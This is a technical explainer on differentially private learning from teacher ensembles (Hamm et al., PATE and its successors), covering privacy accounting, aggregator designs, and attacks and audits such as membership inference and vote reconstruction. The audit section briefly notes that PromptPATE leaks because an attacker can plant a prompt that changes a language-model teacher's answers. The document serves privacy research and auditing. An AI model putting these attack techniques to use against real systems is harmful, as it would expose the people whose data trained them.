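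The theorem shows how the error changes with M, N and epsilon, but its bound is too loose to be useful at the experiments' settings. With 20,000 parties, 50 features, 16,000 auxiliary examples, L = 0.0001, an epsilon of 1, and δ₁ and δ₂ both at 5%, the first term of the bound is about 30,000 and the second is 350, while a student with all-zero weights has a loss of only 0.69. Raising L to 0.1 would reduce these terms to 0.04 and 0.35, but the third term would then be 0.8 for a reference classifier with weights of length 4. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) says the method has weak accuracy guarantees and requires strong assumptions about the model and the loss.

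The bound also measures loss against the teachers' votes, not the true labels, as an ICML reviewer pointed out. If all the teachers are wrong about an example, a student that copies them still has a low loss. Hamm and colleagues warn that the bound does not compare the ensemble with one classifier trained on all the private data. Splitting a fixed dataset among more parties shrinks the noise term but gives each teacher less data, and the bound does not account for this disadvantage. Only experiments can show whether the reduction in noise outweighs it.

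### Three experiments

Hamm and colleagues compared soft labels, majority labels and parameter averaging with two non-private baselines: a classifier trained on the pooled data, and the average accuracy of the parties' own classifiers. A party reveals nothing if it keeps its classifier to itself, so it has little reason to join unless the shared classifier is more accurate than its own.

Hamm, Cao and Belkin set aside about 10% of the training data as unlabeled auxiliary examples and divided the rest among the parties at random. This probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where data differ systematically between phone owners or companies. Every classifier was a logistic regression model, so the experiments do not test how well the method combines different kinds of classifiers. The results for private methods are averages over 100 runs.

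The first experiment used motion-sensor data from smartphones to recognise six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Each of the 1,000 parties had only six examples. The experiment also used 1,000 auxiliary examples and about 3,000 test examples.

| Method | Accuracy without privacy noise |
|---|---|
| Training on pooled data | about 0.90 |
| Majority labels | 0.79 |
| Soft labels | 0.76 |
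| Parameter averaging | 0.67 |
| Local training | about 0.47 |

Without noise, both kinds of students were far more accurate than the local classifiers that taught them. Majority labels worked slightly better than soft labels, perhaps because they discard outvoted teachers' votes, many of which were wrong.

Privacy noise reversed that order. Majority labels were already useless at ε = 10, where smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. Soft labels and parameter averaging stayed ahead of local training until ε fell to about 1.

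The noise formula roughly predicts this point. A student for six activities has 50 weights for each activity, or 300 in total. Its sensitivity with soft labels is √2/(LM), or about 14. At epsilon 1, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 245, while the full set of weights has a length of at most 189, by the same reasoning as before. So with 1,000 parties, the method produced a useful student only at epsilons above about 1.

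The second experiment simulated network operators that want to detect intrusions without sharing their traffic data. Hamm and colleagues used 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 parties with 22 examples each, about 43,000 auxiliary examples and 311,000 test examples. With 20,000 parties, soft labels performed nearly as well as pooled training down to an epsilon of about 0.1, which is a strong guarantee, especially at party level. With fewer parties, accuracy fell sooner as privacy became stricter. Since every party had 22 examples, the larger groups also had more data in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of lower noise.

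In the third experiment, computer users jointly learned to detect malicious web addresses. The training data covered ten days and the test data the following ten, with about 200,000 examples in each set. There were again 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 parties, but each had only nine examples, and there were 16,000 auxiliary examples. The private methods performed much as they had in the intrusion test, but the gap between pooled training and the other methods was larger. Hamm and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples per party. An ICML reviewer noticed that majority labels appeared to become more accurate as privacy became stricter, which should not happen. This may be because accuracy is largely a matter of chance when noise swamps the weights.

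The experiments strongly support soft labels over majority labels for this kind of student. The advantage over parameter averaging is less certain. It was clear in the activity test before noise was added, and Hamm and colleagues report that soft labels also held up better in the intrusion test with 20,000 parties. But another ICML reviewer did not see clear differences between the proposed methods and the earlier work. One possible reason is the amount of noise each method needs. For a fair comparison, Hamm and colleagues gave parameter averaging party-level protection too. With six classes, it then needs twice as much noise as soft labels, but with two classes both methods have a sensitivity of 2/(LM) by the same argument. Any advantage of soft labels in the two-class intrusion and web-address tests must therefore come from a better student before noise is added.

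Hamm and colleagues fixed L at 0.0001 after preliminary experiments, and in two of the tests they used principal component analysis to compress the features to 50 dimensions. If either step used private data, it could leak information that the privacy guarantee does not cover, because the added noise does not protect it. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat the choice of L as part of the private computation. Their procedure trains candidate models with different values of L on separate parts of the data, then uses the exponential mechanism to select one.

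The local baseline also averages over parties that all have the same tiny amount of data, whereas in reality one hospital may have far more patients than the others. Yao, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Stacking with Application to Cross-organizational Diabetes Prediction*, warn that an aggregate may be no better than the best single party's model. They also object that suitable public data is not always available. Hamm and colleagues consider this a minor problem because unlabelled data is usually much easier to collect than labelled data.

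### Protecting the auxiliary data

The basic guarantee does not cover the auxiliary examples. Because the method adds noise to the finished student model, Hamm and colleagues can extend the guarantee to these examples by adding more noise. The extended guarantee protects all of one party's data and one auxiliary example at the same time.

With soft labels, replacing one auxiliary example can change the slope of the training function by up to 2/N. The other N − 1 examples can each change it by up to 2/(MN) through the party's votes. Adding these up and dividing by the original limit of 2/M shows that the noise has to increase by a factor of

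(N + M − 1)/N.

With 20,000 parties and 43,000 auxiliary examples, as in the intrusion test, the factor is about 1.5. In the web-address test, which had only 16,000 auxiliary examples, it would be about 2.2. More auxiliary data brings the factor closer to 1. Majority labels need no extra noise, because their noise already allows for a complete change in the training data.

A hospital could therefore use its own patients' unlabelled scans as auxiliary data and still give those patients formal protection. The factor applies only if each patient contributes one scan, so protecting a patient with several scans at the same epsilon would require more noise.

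## How does PATE count the privacy cost of each label?

Hamm and colleagues add noise once, to the finished student, which restricts what kind of model the student can be. In PATE, Papernot and colleagues add noise to the labels instead, so the student can be any kind of model. They train the student using only the winner of each noisy vote, and they label only a limited number of auxiliary examples because every label adds to the privacy loss.

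PATE can therefore release a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Papernot and colleagues trained 250 random forests on separate parts of the Adult dataset, a set of US census records for predicting income. These forests labelled 500 examples by noisy vote, and a student random forest trained on those labels was 83% accurate, compared with 85% for a non-private model.

### Adding up the labels

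With the original Laplace noise of scale 1/g, each label has an epsilon of 2g, or 0.10 at the usual setting of g = 0.05. The original paper uses this figure in its totals, and Papernot and Goodfellow's *Privacy and machine learning* uses it in its instructions for running the code.

Simple addition gives an epsilon of 10 for 100 labels. Advanced composition does better. For k labels, Papernot and colleagues use

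ε = 4kg² + 2g × √(2k ln(1/δ)).

With 100 labels and a delta of 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 1.0 and 4.8, so epsilon is 5.8. With 1,000 labels and a delta of 10⁻⁶, they are 10 and 16.6, so epsilon is 26.6. An epsilon that large guarantees almost no privacy, because it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

Part of this total comes from loose accounting. A switched vote changes two counts by 1 each, and using the exact Rényi divergence of Laplace noise for both counts gives an epsilon of about 3.6 for the 100 labels and 14.1 for the 1,000. These figures hold however the teachers vote. To lower epsilon much further, the developer has to use fewer labels or show that some of them reveal less than the worst case.

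### Training a student on few labels

Unlabelled examples use none of the privacy budget, so the student should learn as much as possible from them. Papernot and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two models trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to distinguish these from real ones. In PATE, the student is the discriminator. For handwritten digits, it has eleven possible outputs, one for each digit and one for "generated". It learns to classify labelled images by their labels, unlabelled images as any of the ten digits, and generated images as "generated". The student therefore learns what digits look like from the unlabelled images and uses the few labels to learn which digit is which.

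On MNIST the student had 9,000 images, of which the teachers labelled only 100. It classified 98.0% of another 1,000 images correctly, although the noisy vote that supplied its labels was only 93.18% accurate. With 1,000 labels it classified one more image correctly, raising its accuracy to 98.1%. The student needed more labels for the house numbers in SVHN, where its accuracy was 82.7% with 500 labels and 90.7% with 1,000.

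The conditions were favourable because the auxiliary images came from the benchmarks' own test sets and so resembled the private data more closely than most developers could expect. Papernot and colleagues also warn that a student may learn less well from data such as medical records, where the categories are not designed to look distinct.

PATE's developers also tried other ways to reduce the number of labels the student needed. Giving the student the teachers' full vote shares instead of only the winning label made it slightly more accurate on SVHN, but not enough to justify the extra privacy loss. For a student trained without a GAN, labelling the images with the least certain predictions raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over labelling the same number of arbitrary images, but the GAN still gave the best results.

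### Charging less when teachers agree

The worst-case privacy loss for a label assumes a close vote, in which one teacher can easily change the result. When the teachers strongly agree, releasing the winning label reveals very little, so data-dependent accounting assigns it a smaller privacy loss.

In the earlier example, 250 teachers choose among ten labels, the leader gets 200 votes, the runner-up gets 50, and g is 0.05. The calculation starts with q, an upper bound on the chance that noise makes another label win. The formula from the earlier section gives a q of 0.24%.

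On a neighbouring dataset, another label wins with probability at most e^(2g) × q, or 0.27%. The leader therefore wins at least 99.76% of the time on the real dataset and at least 99.73% of the time on its neighbour. Seeing the leader win multiplies an attacker's odds by at most 1.0003. Seeing another label win could multiply them by up to 1.105, but this rarely happens.

The Rényi cost averages over both cases. At order r, it is at most

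1/(r − 1) × log[(1 − q) × ((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2g) q))^(r−1) + q × e^(2g(r−1))].

The first term inside the logarithm covers the expected winner, and the second covers all the other labels. The expression approaches zero as q does. At order 9, the label in this example has a privacy cost of 0.00062. The worst-case rule in the original paper, 2g²r, gives 0.045, 73 times as much.

The reduction in privacy cost for clear votes disappears long before a tie. If the vote is 135 to 115, q is about 30% and the formula gives 0.064, more than the worst-case cost of 0.045. Papernot and colleagues always use the smaller value. They then add the privacy costs of all the labels at each order and convert the totals to epsilon. One close vote can add as much to the total as 73 clear ones, so a few hard images can use up most of the privacy budget.

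This accounting gave an epsilon of 2.04 for the MNIST student with 100 labels and 8.19 for the SVHN student with 1,000. Part of each epsilon comes from the conversion rather than the labels. The calculation covered orders only up to 9, so at a delta of 10⁻⁵ the conversion adds at least ln(100,000)/8, or 1.44. The 100 MNIST labels therefore account for at most 0.60 of the 2.04. In another test, on hospital records of diabetic patients, the reported epsilon was 1.44, the lowest value this procedure can produce. Higher orders might have lowered it. For 100 labels as clear as the 200–50 vote, order 9 gives an epsilon of 1.50 and order 33 gives 0.56.

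### Publishing an epsilon that depends on private data

A developer can announce a worst-case epsilon before anyone looks at the data. The lower, data-dependent epsilon is calculated from the teachers' votes, so publishing its exact value also releases private information without protection. An attacker who knows every record except Alice's could use that value to infer whether her data changed a teacher's votes.

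Adding noise to the published privacy cost is difficult because one changed record can change a teacher's vote on every query, which in the worst case changes the privacy cost of every label. Noise large enough to mask that change would make the published figure useless.

For most real votes, however, one teacher makes little difference. The local sensitivity of the total is the most it can change when one record changes in the actual dataset. Using this to set the noise would be unsafe, because a neighbouring dataset might have a much larger local sensitivity, and the amount of noise would then help an attacker tell the two apart. Nissim and colleagues, in the paper that introduced sample-and-aggregate, solved this problem with smooth sensitivity:

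S(D) = the maximum over d ≥ 0 of e^(−bd) × (the largest local sensitivity within d changes of D).

This measure, S, accounts for datasets with high local sensitivity even if they are many changes away, but their weight falls exponentially with distance. S differs between neighbouring datasets by a factor of at most e^b, where b is a small constant. The amount of noise therefore reveals little, and the developer can include that small leak in the privacy cost.

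Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, work through an example of 640 MNIST queries. The labels have a Rényi cost of 1.18 at order 14, which they convert to an epsilon of 2.00. The smooth sensitivity averages 0.0618, and they multiply it by 6.23 to get noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. Publishing the noisy figure adds 0.52 to the Rényi cost, so the result is 2.52 plus the noise. The conversion divides by 14, but their theorem requires 13, and correcting this raises 2.00 to 2.07 and 2.52 to 2.59. They chose several of the constants with full knowledge of the votes and describe the result as somewhat optimistic.

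The main ε values in the original paper, 2.04 for MNIST and 8.19 for SVHN, were calculated without this step. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that the noise would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN.

Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023) point out in *Generalized PTR* that publishing the data-dependent epsilon privately does not improve the algorithm's guarantee. Differential privacy requires a limit that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, but the epsilon of 2.04 holds only for the dataset that produced these votes. A developer who would have released the student regardless of the votes can formally promise only the worst-case epsilon, which for 100 labels is 5.8 by the paper's formula or about 3.6 with the tighter accounting.

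In their solution, the developer fixes a privacy budget in advance, computes a noisy upper bound on the data-dependent privacy cost, and releases the student only if the bound is within the budget. The final epsilon is the budget plus the privacy cost of this test, and delta includes the small chance that the test passes when it should fail. This gives a real guarantee that can be close to the data-dependent figure, but the developer must be willing to publish nothing if the teachers disagree too much.

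### Gaussian noise and other shapes

The 2018 version of PATE replaces Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Switching one vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the vector of counts changes by a Euclidean distance of √2. The Rényi privacy cost of each label is therefore r/σ² at every order r, twice what it would be if only one count changed by 1.

Gaussian noise rarely takes extreme values, which matters most when the leading label is far ahead. If the runner-up is G votes behind, the chance that it overtakes the leader is ½ × erfc(G/(2σ)), where erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the area in a Gaussian's tails. With σ = 20, the worst-case privacy cost is about the same as for Laplace noise with g = 0.05 under the tighter accounting.

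| Vote gap | Chance of overtaking, Laplace | Chance of overtaking, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 24% |
| 60 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.02% |

Gaussian noise's advantage over Laplace noise grows with the number of possible labels, because each additional label is another chance for noise to produce the wrong winner. Suppose there are 150 labels and the leading one is 100 votes ahead of every other. With Gaussian noise, adding up the chances that each other label overtakes the leader gives an upper bound of 3% on the probability of a wrong winner. With Laplace noise, the sum exceeds 100%, so it gives no useful bound, and the teachers' agreement does not reduce the calculated privacy loss.

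Papernot and colleagues compared Gaussian and Laplace noise on Glyph, a set of images of 150 printed symbols from more than 500,000 computer fonts. With 1,000 teachers, Gaussian noise consistently had a lower privacy cost at the same label accuracy. To illustrate the difference, they mistakenly say that Gaussian noise has about a one in ten million chance of producing the wrong winner when the vote gap is 4σ. Their own formula gives 0.23%.

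Other noise distributions seem to offer little improvement over Laplace and Gaussian noise. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) compared label accuracy at equal epsilon for noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|^p / s), where s sets the width. Laplace noise has p = 1 and Gaussian noise has p = 2. The comparison used 10,000 of the original PATE vote counts for each of MNIST and SVHN, and 20 values of p between 1 and 4. Values from 1 to 2.5 worked about equally well, and larger ones were slightly worse.

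The shape mattered more in simulated votes with 25 labels than in votes with two labels, and the best value was close to 2. This fits the Glyph result, where there were many labels and Gaussian noise clearly helped. However, the privacy proof that Rinberg and colleagues use assumes that adding a record can only raise vote counts. In PATE, an added record can make a teacher switch its vote, which lowers one count and raises another, so their epsilons are too low for PATE. This error affects every shape, so it may not change their ranking much.

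Gaussian noise normally requires a delta above zero. Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024) prove in *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* that delta can be zero for a noisy vote if the counts are bounded. Vote counts are always bounded, because no label can get more votes than there are teachers. Their privacy bounds were tighter than the standard ones when privacy was strict and data scarce.

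### Declining to answer

Close votes cost the most privacy, and their winners are also the most likely to be wrong. The student would be better off without them, but a fixed rule for refusing them would not be private. The confident aggregator, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore adds noise to the refusal as well:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the leader's vote count.
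2. If the result is below a threshold T, give no answer, and the student discards the example.
3. Otherwise, hold a new noisy vote with a smaller standard deviation σ₂ and release the winner.

The check adds to the privacy loss on every query, while the answer adds to it only when the query passes. The check can add little because it needs only a rough estimate of the teachers' agreement. One record can change the top label's vote count by at most 1, so the check adds r/(2σ₁²). On MNIST, σ₁ was 150 and σ₂ was 40, so an answer added 28 times as much privacy loss as a check.

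With so much noise, the filter is crude. On MNIST, where the threshold was 200 votes out of 250, a unanimous vote passes 63% of the time and a label with half the votes passes 31% of the time. On SVHN the threshold was 300, more than the number of teachers, so even unanimous votes pass only 40% of the time. Discarding good examples does little harm when unlabelled data is plentiful.

The interactive aggregator also avoids paying for labels the student could predict itself. The student first gives each label j a probability p_j. The system then computes the largest value of

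n_j − M × p_j

over all the labels, where n_j is the number of votes for label j and M is the number of teachers. A large value means that many teachers support a label the student considers unlikely. The system adds noise and compares the result with a threshold. If it passes, the teachers answer as before. If it fails and the student is confident, the student trains on its own prediction, which costs nothing beyond the check. If it fails and the student is unsure, the example is dropped.

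In the second round of the Glyph experiment, there were 5,000 teachers, the threshold was 3,500 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2,000. Suppose 4,800 teachers vote for the letter "a". If the student already gives "a" a probability of 90%, equivalent to 4,500 votes, the difference is only 300 votes and the system answers about 5% of the time. If the student gives "a" a probability of 5%, the difference is 4,550 votes and the system answers about 70% of the time. The student's predictions need no further protection because the student has learned only from differentially private labels.

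A new student can't make useful predictions, so Papernot and colleagues used the confident aggregator for the first round. It answered about 3,400 of 6,000 queries, which brought epsilon to 0.59. They then submitted 10,000 more queries to the interactive aggregator, which raised epsilon to 0.84. The checks used between a third and half of the privacy budget.

### Results

All the epsilons below are data-dependent and exclude the privacy loss from publishing them. Delta is 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and Adult, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph. "Laplace" is the original aggregator, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model trained without privacy.

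| Dataset | Aggregator | Teachers | Queries answered | Epsilon | Student accuracy | Non-private accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 250 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Laplace | 250 | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 250 | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 250 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
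| SVHN | Confident | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 250 | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident | 250 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive | 5,000 | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The confident aggregator gave a lower epsilon and a more accurate student than the Laplace aggregator on every dataset. The benefit was largest on SVHN, where the student received three times as many labels and epsilon still fell from 8.19 to 4.96.

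For MNIST, it is possible to check how much of the low epsilon depends on the discount for agreement. At σ = 40, each answer costs r/1,600, so 286 answers cost 0.179r. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, the conversion gives

ε = 0.179r + 11.5/(r − 1),

which is lowest at an order of about 9, where epsilon is 3.05. Adding 640 checks brings it to 3.17. The reported figure is 1.97, so data-dependent accounting saves a little over a third.

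The worst-case epsilon of 3.17 holds only if the developer had planned to stop after 286 answers. With other votes, all 640 queries might have passed the check, and epsilon would then be 4.78. With a limit of 286 answers, the newer design still has a lower worst-case epsilon than the original, which reaches about 3.6 after only 100 answers.

The discount matters much more for Glyph. Papernot and colleagues calculate that standard advanced composition would give epsilons of 8.42 for the confident student and 10.14 for the interactive one, compared with the reported 2.03 and 0.837. The reported values therefore depend heavily on how strongly these teachers agreed.

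Some of the Glyph results also differ between the paper's text and its table of results, which the table above follows. In the text, the confident student has an accuracy of 73.5% at an epsilon of 1.02, and the interactive student needed 10,422 answers. In both versions, the students are much less accurate than the non-private model.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that this gap comes from the quality of the data. Some symbols are five times as common as others, so a student needs many labels to see enough of the rare symbols, and at least 10% of the images have wrong labels. Even a model trained on 200,000 labelled queries was only 77% accurate. The Glyph student also used virtual adversarial training instead of the GAN used for the MNIST and SVHN students. This method teaches a model to keep its prediction the same when an image changes slightly in the direction most likely to alter that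 prediction.

### How many teachers?

Larger ensembles tolerate more noise, and with Gaussian noise the privacy benefit is quadratic. If the number of teachers doubles and they agree as strongly as before, the gap between the top two vote counts doubles, so σ can double without changing the chance of a wrong winner. The worst-case Rényi privacy loss for each label then falls to a quarter.

The amount of data each teacher needs to learn from limits how many teachers an ensemble can have. Glyph has 65 million private training images, so Papernot and colleagues could try ensembles of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 teachers. Larger ensembles gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy, and even in the largest, each teacher had 13,000 images. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so each of 5,000 teachers would get 12, or about one image per digit. Papernot and colleagues expect tasks with more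 labels to need more teachers.

The trade-off is less severe when only the labels are private. An advertising network, for example, may already know which users saw an advertisement but not which of them bought the product. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) adapted PATE to this case. It uses the private dataset, with its labels removed, as the auxiliary data, so the developer does not have to find any elsewhere.

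Each teacher still gets only its own share of the labels, but it can train on every unlabelled example in the dataset. The teachers and the student all use FixMatch, a newer method for learning from few labels. In FixMatch, a partly trained model labels slightly altered images. Where the model is confident, FixMatch trains it to give the same label to heavily altered copies. Malek and colleagues still had to balance the number of teachers against the number of labels each teacher gets.

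## Who is protected, and do the guarantees hold up under attack?

Researchers have attacked and audited PATE and several methods derived from it, and none of their results contradicts PATE's privacy theorem. The failures involved systems that left out the noise, code that broke the theorem's conditions, or information that the theorem does not cover. What the theorem covers depends on how the developer splits the data.

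### What one partition covers

Hamm and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds when all of one party's data is replaced, so a phone owner with six motion recordings and a hospital with a million admissions get the same epsilon. A patient who appears at only one hospital is protected at least as well as that hospital. The guarantee does not hide how many parties took part, because the proof keeps that number fixed.

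Papernot and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in one training example, but their proof requires only that the differences be confined to one teacher's partition, however large they are. In the largest Glyph ensemble, the guarantee would hold even if all 13,000 images in one partition changed at once.

A developer can protect people instead of records by putting all of a user's records into the same partition. The guarantee then covers the user at the original epsilon, with no extra noise. Converting a record-level guarantee through group privacy would multiply epsilon by the number of records the user has.

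### Records in several partitions

The protection weakens when one person's records reach several teachers. In Hamm and colleagues' setting, a patient who has attended three of the hospitals can change three classifiers. This shifts the share of positive votes by up to 3/M on every auxiliary example, and the student's weights can move three times as far as if she had attended only one. If the hospitals release the student at an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for her records as a whole has an epsilon of 3, and for a patient with records at k hospitals it would be k.

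The same holds for PATE's original Laplace noise. A person with records in k partitions can change k votes, so each label has an epsilon of 2gk instead of 2g. With g = 0.05 and five partitions, epsilon is 0.50 per label instead of 0.10.

With Gaussian noise, epsilon grows somewhat more than k-fold for someone with records in k partitions. Those records can move k votes from one label to another, which changes the vote counts by a Euclidean distance of k√2, so the Rényi privacy loss grows with the square of k. The confident aggregator's 286 MNIST answers had a worst-case epsilon of 3.05, not counting the privacy loss from its checks. For someone with records in five partitions, the same calculation gives 18.8 at the same delta.

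Random splitting often spreads one person's records across many partitions. If a developer assigns records to 250 teachers at random, a person with 20 records will have them in about 19 partitions, and the epsilon for those 286 answers rises to 119. The real leak is probably far smaller, because one record among hundreds seldom changes a teacher's vote, but a proof of the guarantee cannot be based on that. Grouping records by person avoids the problem if the developer can tell which records belong together. Separate hospitals often cannot do this without comparing patient lists.

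### Who must be trusted

Differential privacy does not protect data from whoever computes the released output. In Hamm and colleagues' method, this is the trusted entity, and a party that sends it a nearest-neighbour classifier also sends its training records, because the classifier contains them. In PATE, the developer usually holds both the data and the teachers. If separate parties hold the teachers, the aggregator still sees their votes before adding noise, unless the parties use cryptographic voting.

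Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, measured how much a curious aggregator can learn. In federated distillation, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends the aggregator the model's outputs for a set of public examples. The aggregator combines the outputs and sends the result back for the participants to train on. The private data and the models stay with the participants, but nobody adds noise.

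Shi and colleagues simulated ten participants and three versions of the method. The server followed the protocol, but it chose the public examples and could include the records it was testing for membership. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it identified up to 35.76% of a participant's training records at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure fell to 12.89% for the same version when each participant had a very uneven mix of classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the server identified at most 3.3% with any version, compared with 1% for random guessing.

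The server could also estimate how much of a participant's data belonged to each class. A model trained on many cats assigns too high a probability to "cat", even for a picture of a horse. When the class mixes in CIFAR-10 data were very uneven, the server's largest error for any class averaged 16 percentage points, compared with 57 for random guesses. A server might be able to use a hospital's model to estimate what proportion of patients have each diagnosis.

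Participants can refuse to answer for records they trained on, but this helps only partly. The server can estimate the missing outputs from the answers it does get, and Shi and colleagues still detected about 4.5% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on training and adds noise to every update, worked better. The smallest amount of noise they tested cut detection from 15.76% to 2.86%, but accuracy fell from 59% to 49%. Epsilon was still above 10,000, which formally guarantees nothing, so a stronger attack might undo this benefit. At an epsilon of 231, detection was close to guessing, but accuracy was only 21%.

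PATE's aggregator may receive less information than this server, because its teachers can send a single label instead of a full list of probabilities. Hamm and colleagues' trusted entity receives more, because it has the classifiers themselves and can query them without limit.

### Students trained without noise

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how well private data is protected without added noise, when the only safeguard is that the student never trains on it. They trained one teacher on private data, had it label other examples with its full probabilities, and trained a student on those labels. They then ran membership inference against the student, using imitation teachers and students much as Shokri and colleagues had used shadow models.

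Attacks on the student cannot be more powerful than the best attack on the teacher, because the student is post-processing of the teacher. Distillation weakened the attack on average, but it remained nearly as powerful for many records. For 5% of the teacher's examples, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on shopping records and 4 on Texas hospital records. The records most exposed before distillation also tended to be the most exposed afterwards.

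Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only its outputs for ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had made the teacher's outputs for them slightly more bird-like.

The leak grew when the student's examples included near-copies of the teacher's, and when an attacker planted mislabelled examples in the teacher's data. PATE's guarantee for its votes holds in both cases, because the proof assumes nothing about the other records or about which examples the teachers label. Sharper labels, which put nearly all the probability on one class, reduced the leak. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the attack detected about four times as many members with the softest labels as with the sharpest.

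This experiment used a single teacher and no noise, so it does not test PATE, but it shows that PATE's privacy can't be explained simply by the student never seeing the data.

The student's own training examples were also poorly protected. Even attackers who had to train substitutes for the real teacher detected up to about 1% of those examples at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, ten times what guessing would achieve. In PATE, these examples are the auxiliary data, which the guarantee does not cover.

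### Estimating the hidden votes

PATE publishes only the winning label, but the noise can reveal the vote counts behind it. If a user submits the same image many times, PATE draws new noise each time, and the runner-up wins more often when the vote is close, so the user can estimate the gap from how often each label wins. With two labels and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40, the runner-up wins 19% of the time if it is 50 votes behind and 0.4% of the time if it is 150 behind.

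*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) used this to reconstruct the votes of PATE's 250 teachers on 15 MNIST images and 15 SVHN images. The attack stayed within the epsilons that Papernot and colleagues reported for the confident aggregator, 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, it assigned 11% of the votes to the wrong label on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. With 10,000 queries per image, the error was often as low as 3%.

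More noise made the estimates more accurate. Without noise, an observer would see only the winner. With a standard deviation of 40, a runner-up that is 150 votes behind wins about 4 times in 1,000, too rarely for a good estimate. With a standard deviation of 100, it wins about 144 times in 1,000. Yet more noise also strengthens the formal guarantee. For 10,000 answers at a delta of 10⁻⁵, the worst-case epsilon is 23 with a standard deviation of 40 and 7.8 with a standard deviation of 100.

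The vote counts can be sensitive because they reveal how unusual a person's record is compared with the training data. Wang and colleagues trained 250 random forests on census records to predict income, after removing every column about education. They then guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed. PhD holders make up only about 1% of the data, so each teacher trains on few of them and the teachers disagree about them more often. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of the people flagged had one. In the real population, most of the people flagged would not have a PhD, because PhDs are rare.

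None of this contradicts the theorem, because differential privacy limits how much the answers depend on any one teacher's data, and a vote of 150 to 100 produces almost the same answers as a vote of 149 to 101. An error of 3% is 7 or 8 votes out of 250, too coarse to show how one teacher voted. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) points out that an attacker who knows every record but one can in principle already work out every vote except that of the teacher whose partition contains the unknown record. The noise protects that remaining vote, which is the only one that needs protection.

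The PhD holder in this example, who is the subject of the query, is also not in the training data, so PATE's theorem does not cover her. Many people would expect a system with a privacy guarantee to protect her, which is why Wang and colleagues say the attack violates privacy norms even though it is consistent with the definition of differential privacy.

An operator can store each answer and return it whenever a user repeats the query. This fails if the user changes the image slightly each time, and it is impossible if the system keeps queries secret from the operator. Releasing a student model avoids the problem for its users' queries, which never reach the teachers.

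### Auditing four methods

A privacy theorem gives an upper limit on how much an algorithm leaks, and an audit gives a lower limit. The audit runs the algorithm many times on two neighbouring datasets and measures how well an attacker can tell the outputs apart. If the measured leak exceeds the theoretical limit, either the proof or the code is wrong.

Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, carried out the first such audit of methods that answer queries with noisy votes. Besides PATE, they tested three relatives:

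- CaPC, in which separate parties with fixed datasets vote through a cryptographic protocol
- PromptPATE, in which each teacher is a language model with one private example in its prompt
- Private-kNN, in which the private examples most similar to the query vote with their own labels

The three attackers had different powers. The first added an ordinary record to the data and then repeated the query that would best reveal it. The second added a mislabelled record and also repeated a query. The third could add a bad record but saw answers only to ordinary test queries, much like a student in PATE.

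A single answer leaks so little that Chadha and colleagues needed about 100 million trials per query to measure the leakage. They could not train that many ensembles, so for PATE and CaPC they estimated how often teachers vote for each label and drew simulated votes from those estimates. The ensembles had 200 or 250 teachers, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20 to 40.

With repeated queries, PATE leaked least, CaPC more, and PromptPATE nearly as much as the votes allowed. Leakage was greater where one record could more easily flip a vote. Each PromptPATE teacher depends on a single example, so changing it reliably changes the vote. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, and the effect of one extra record depends on what else its teacher receives. The proof's assumption that a teacher can change arbitrarily is therefore realistic for PromptPATE but very cautious for PATE.

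All three methods leaked much less when the attacker could not choose the queries. For PATE, the measured leak was negligible, which is reassuring when the student model learns from ordinary examples. PromptPATE still leaked a significant amount, because an attacker could plant a prompt that changed a teacher's answer to every query. For Private-kNN, the leak stayed far below the theoretical limit even against the strongest attackers.

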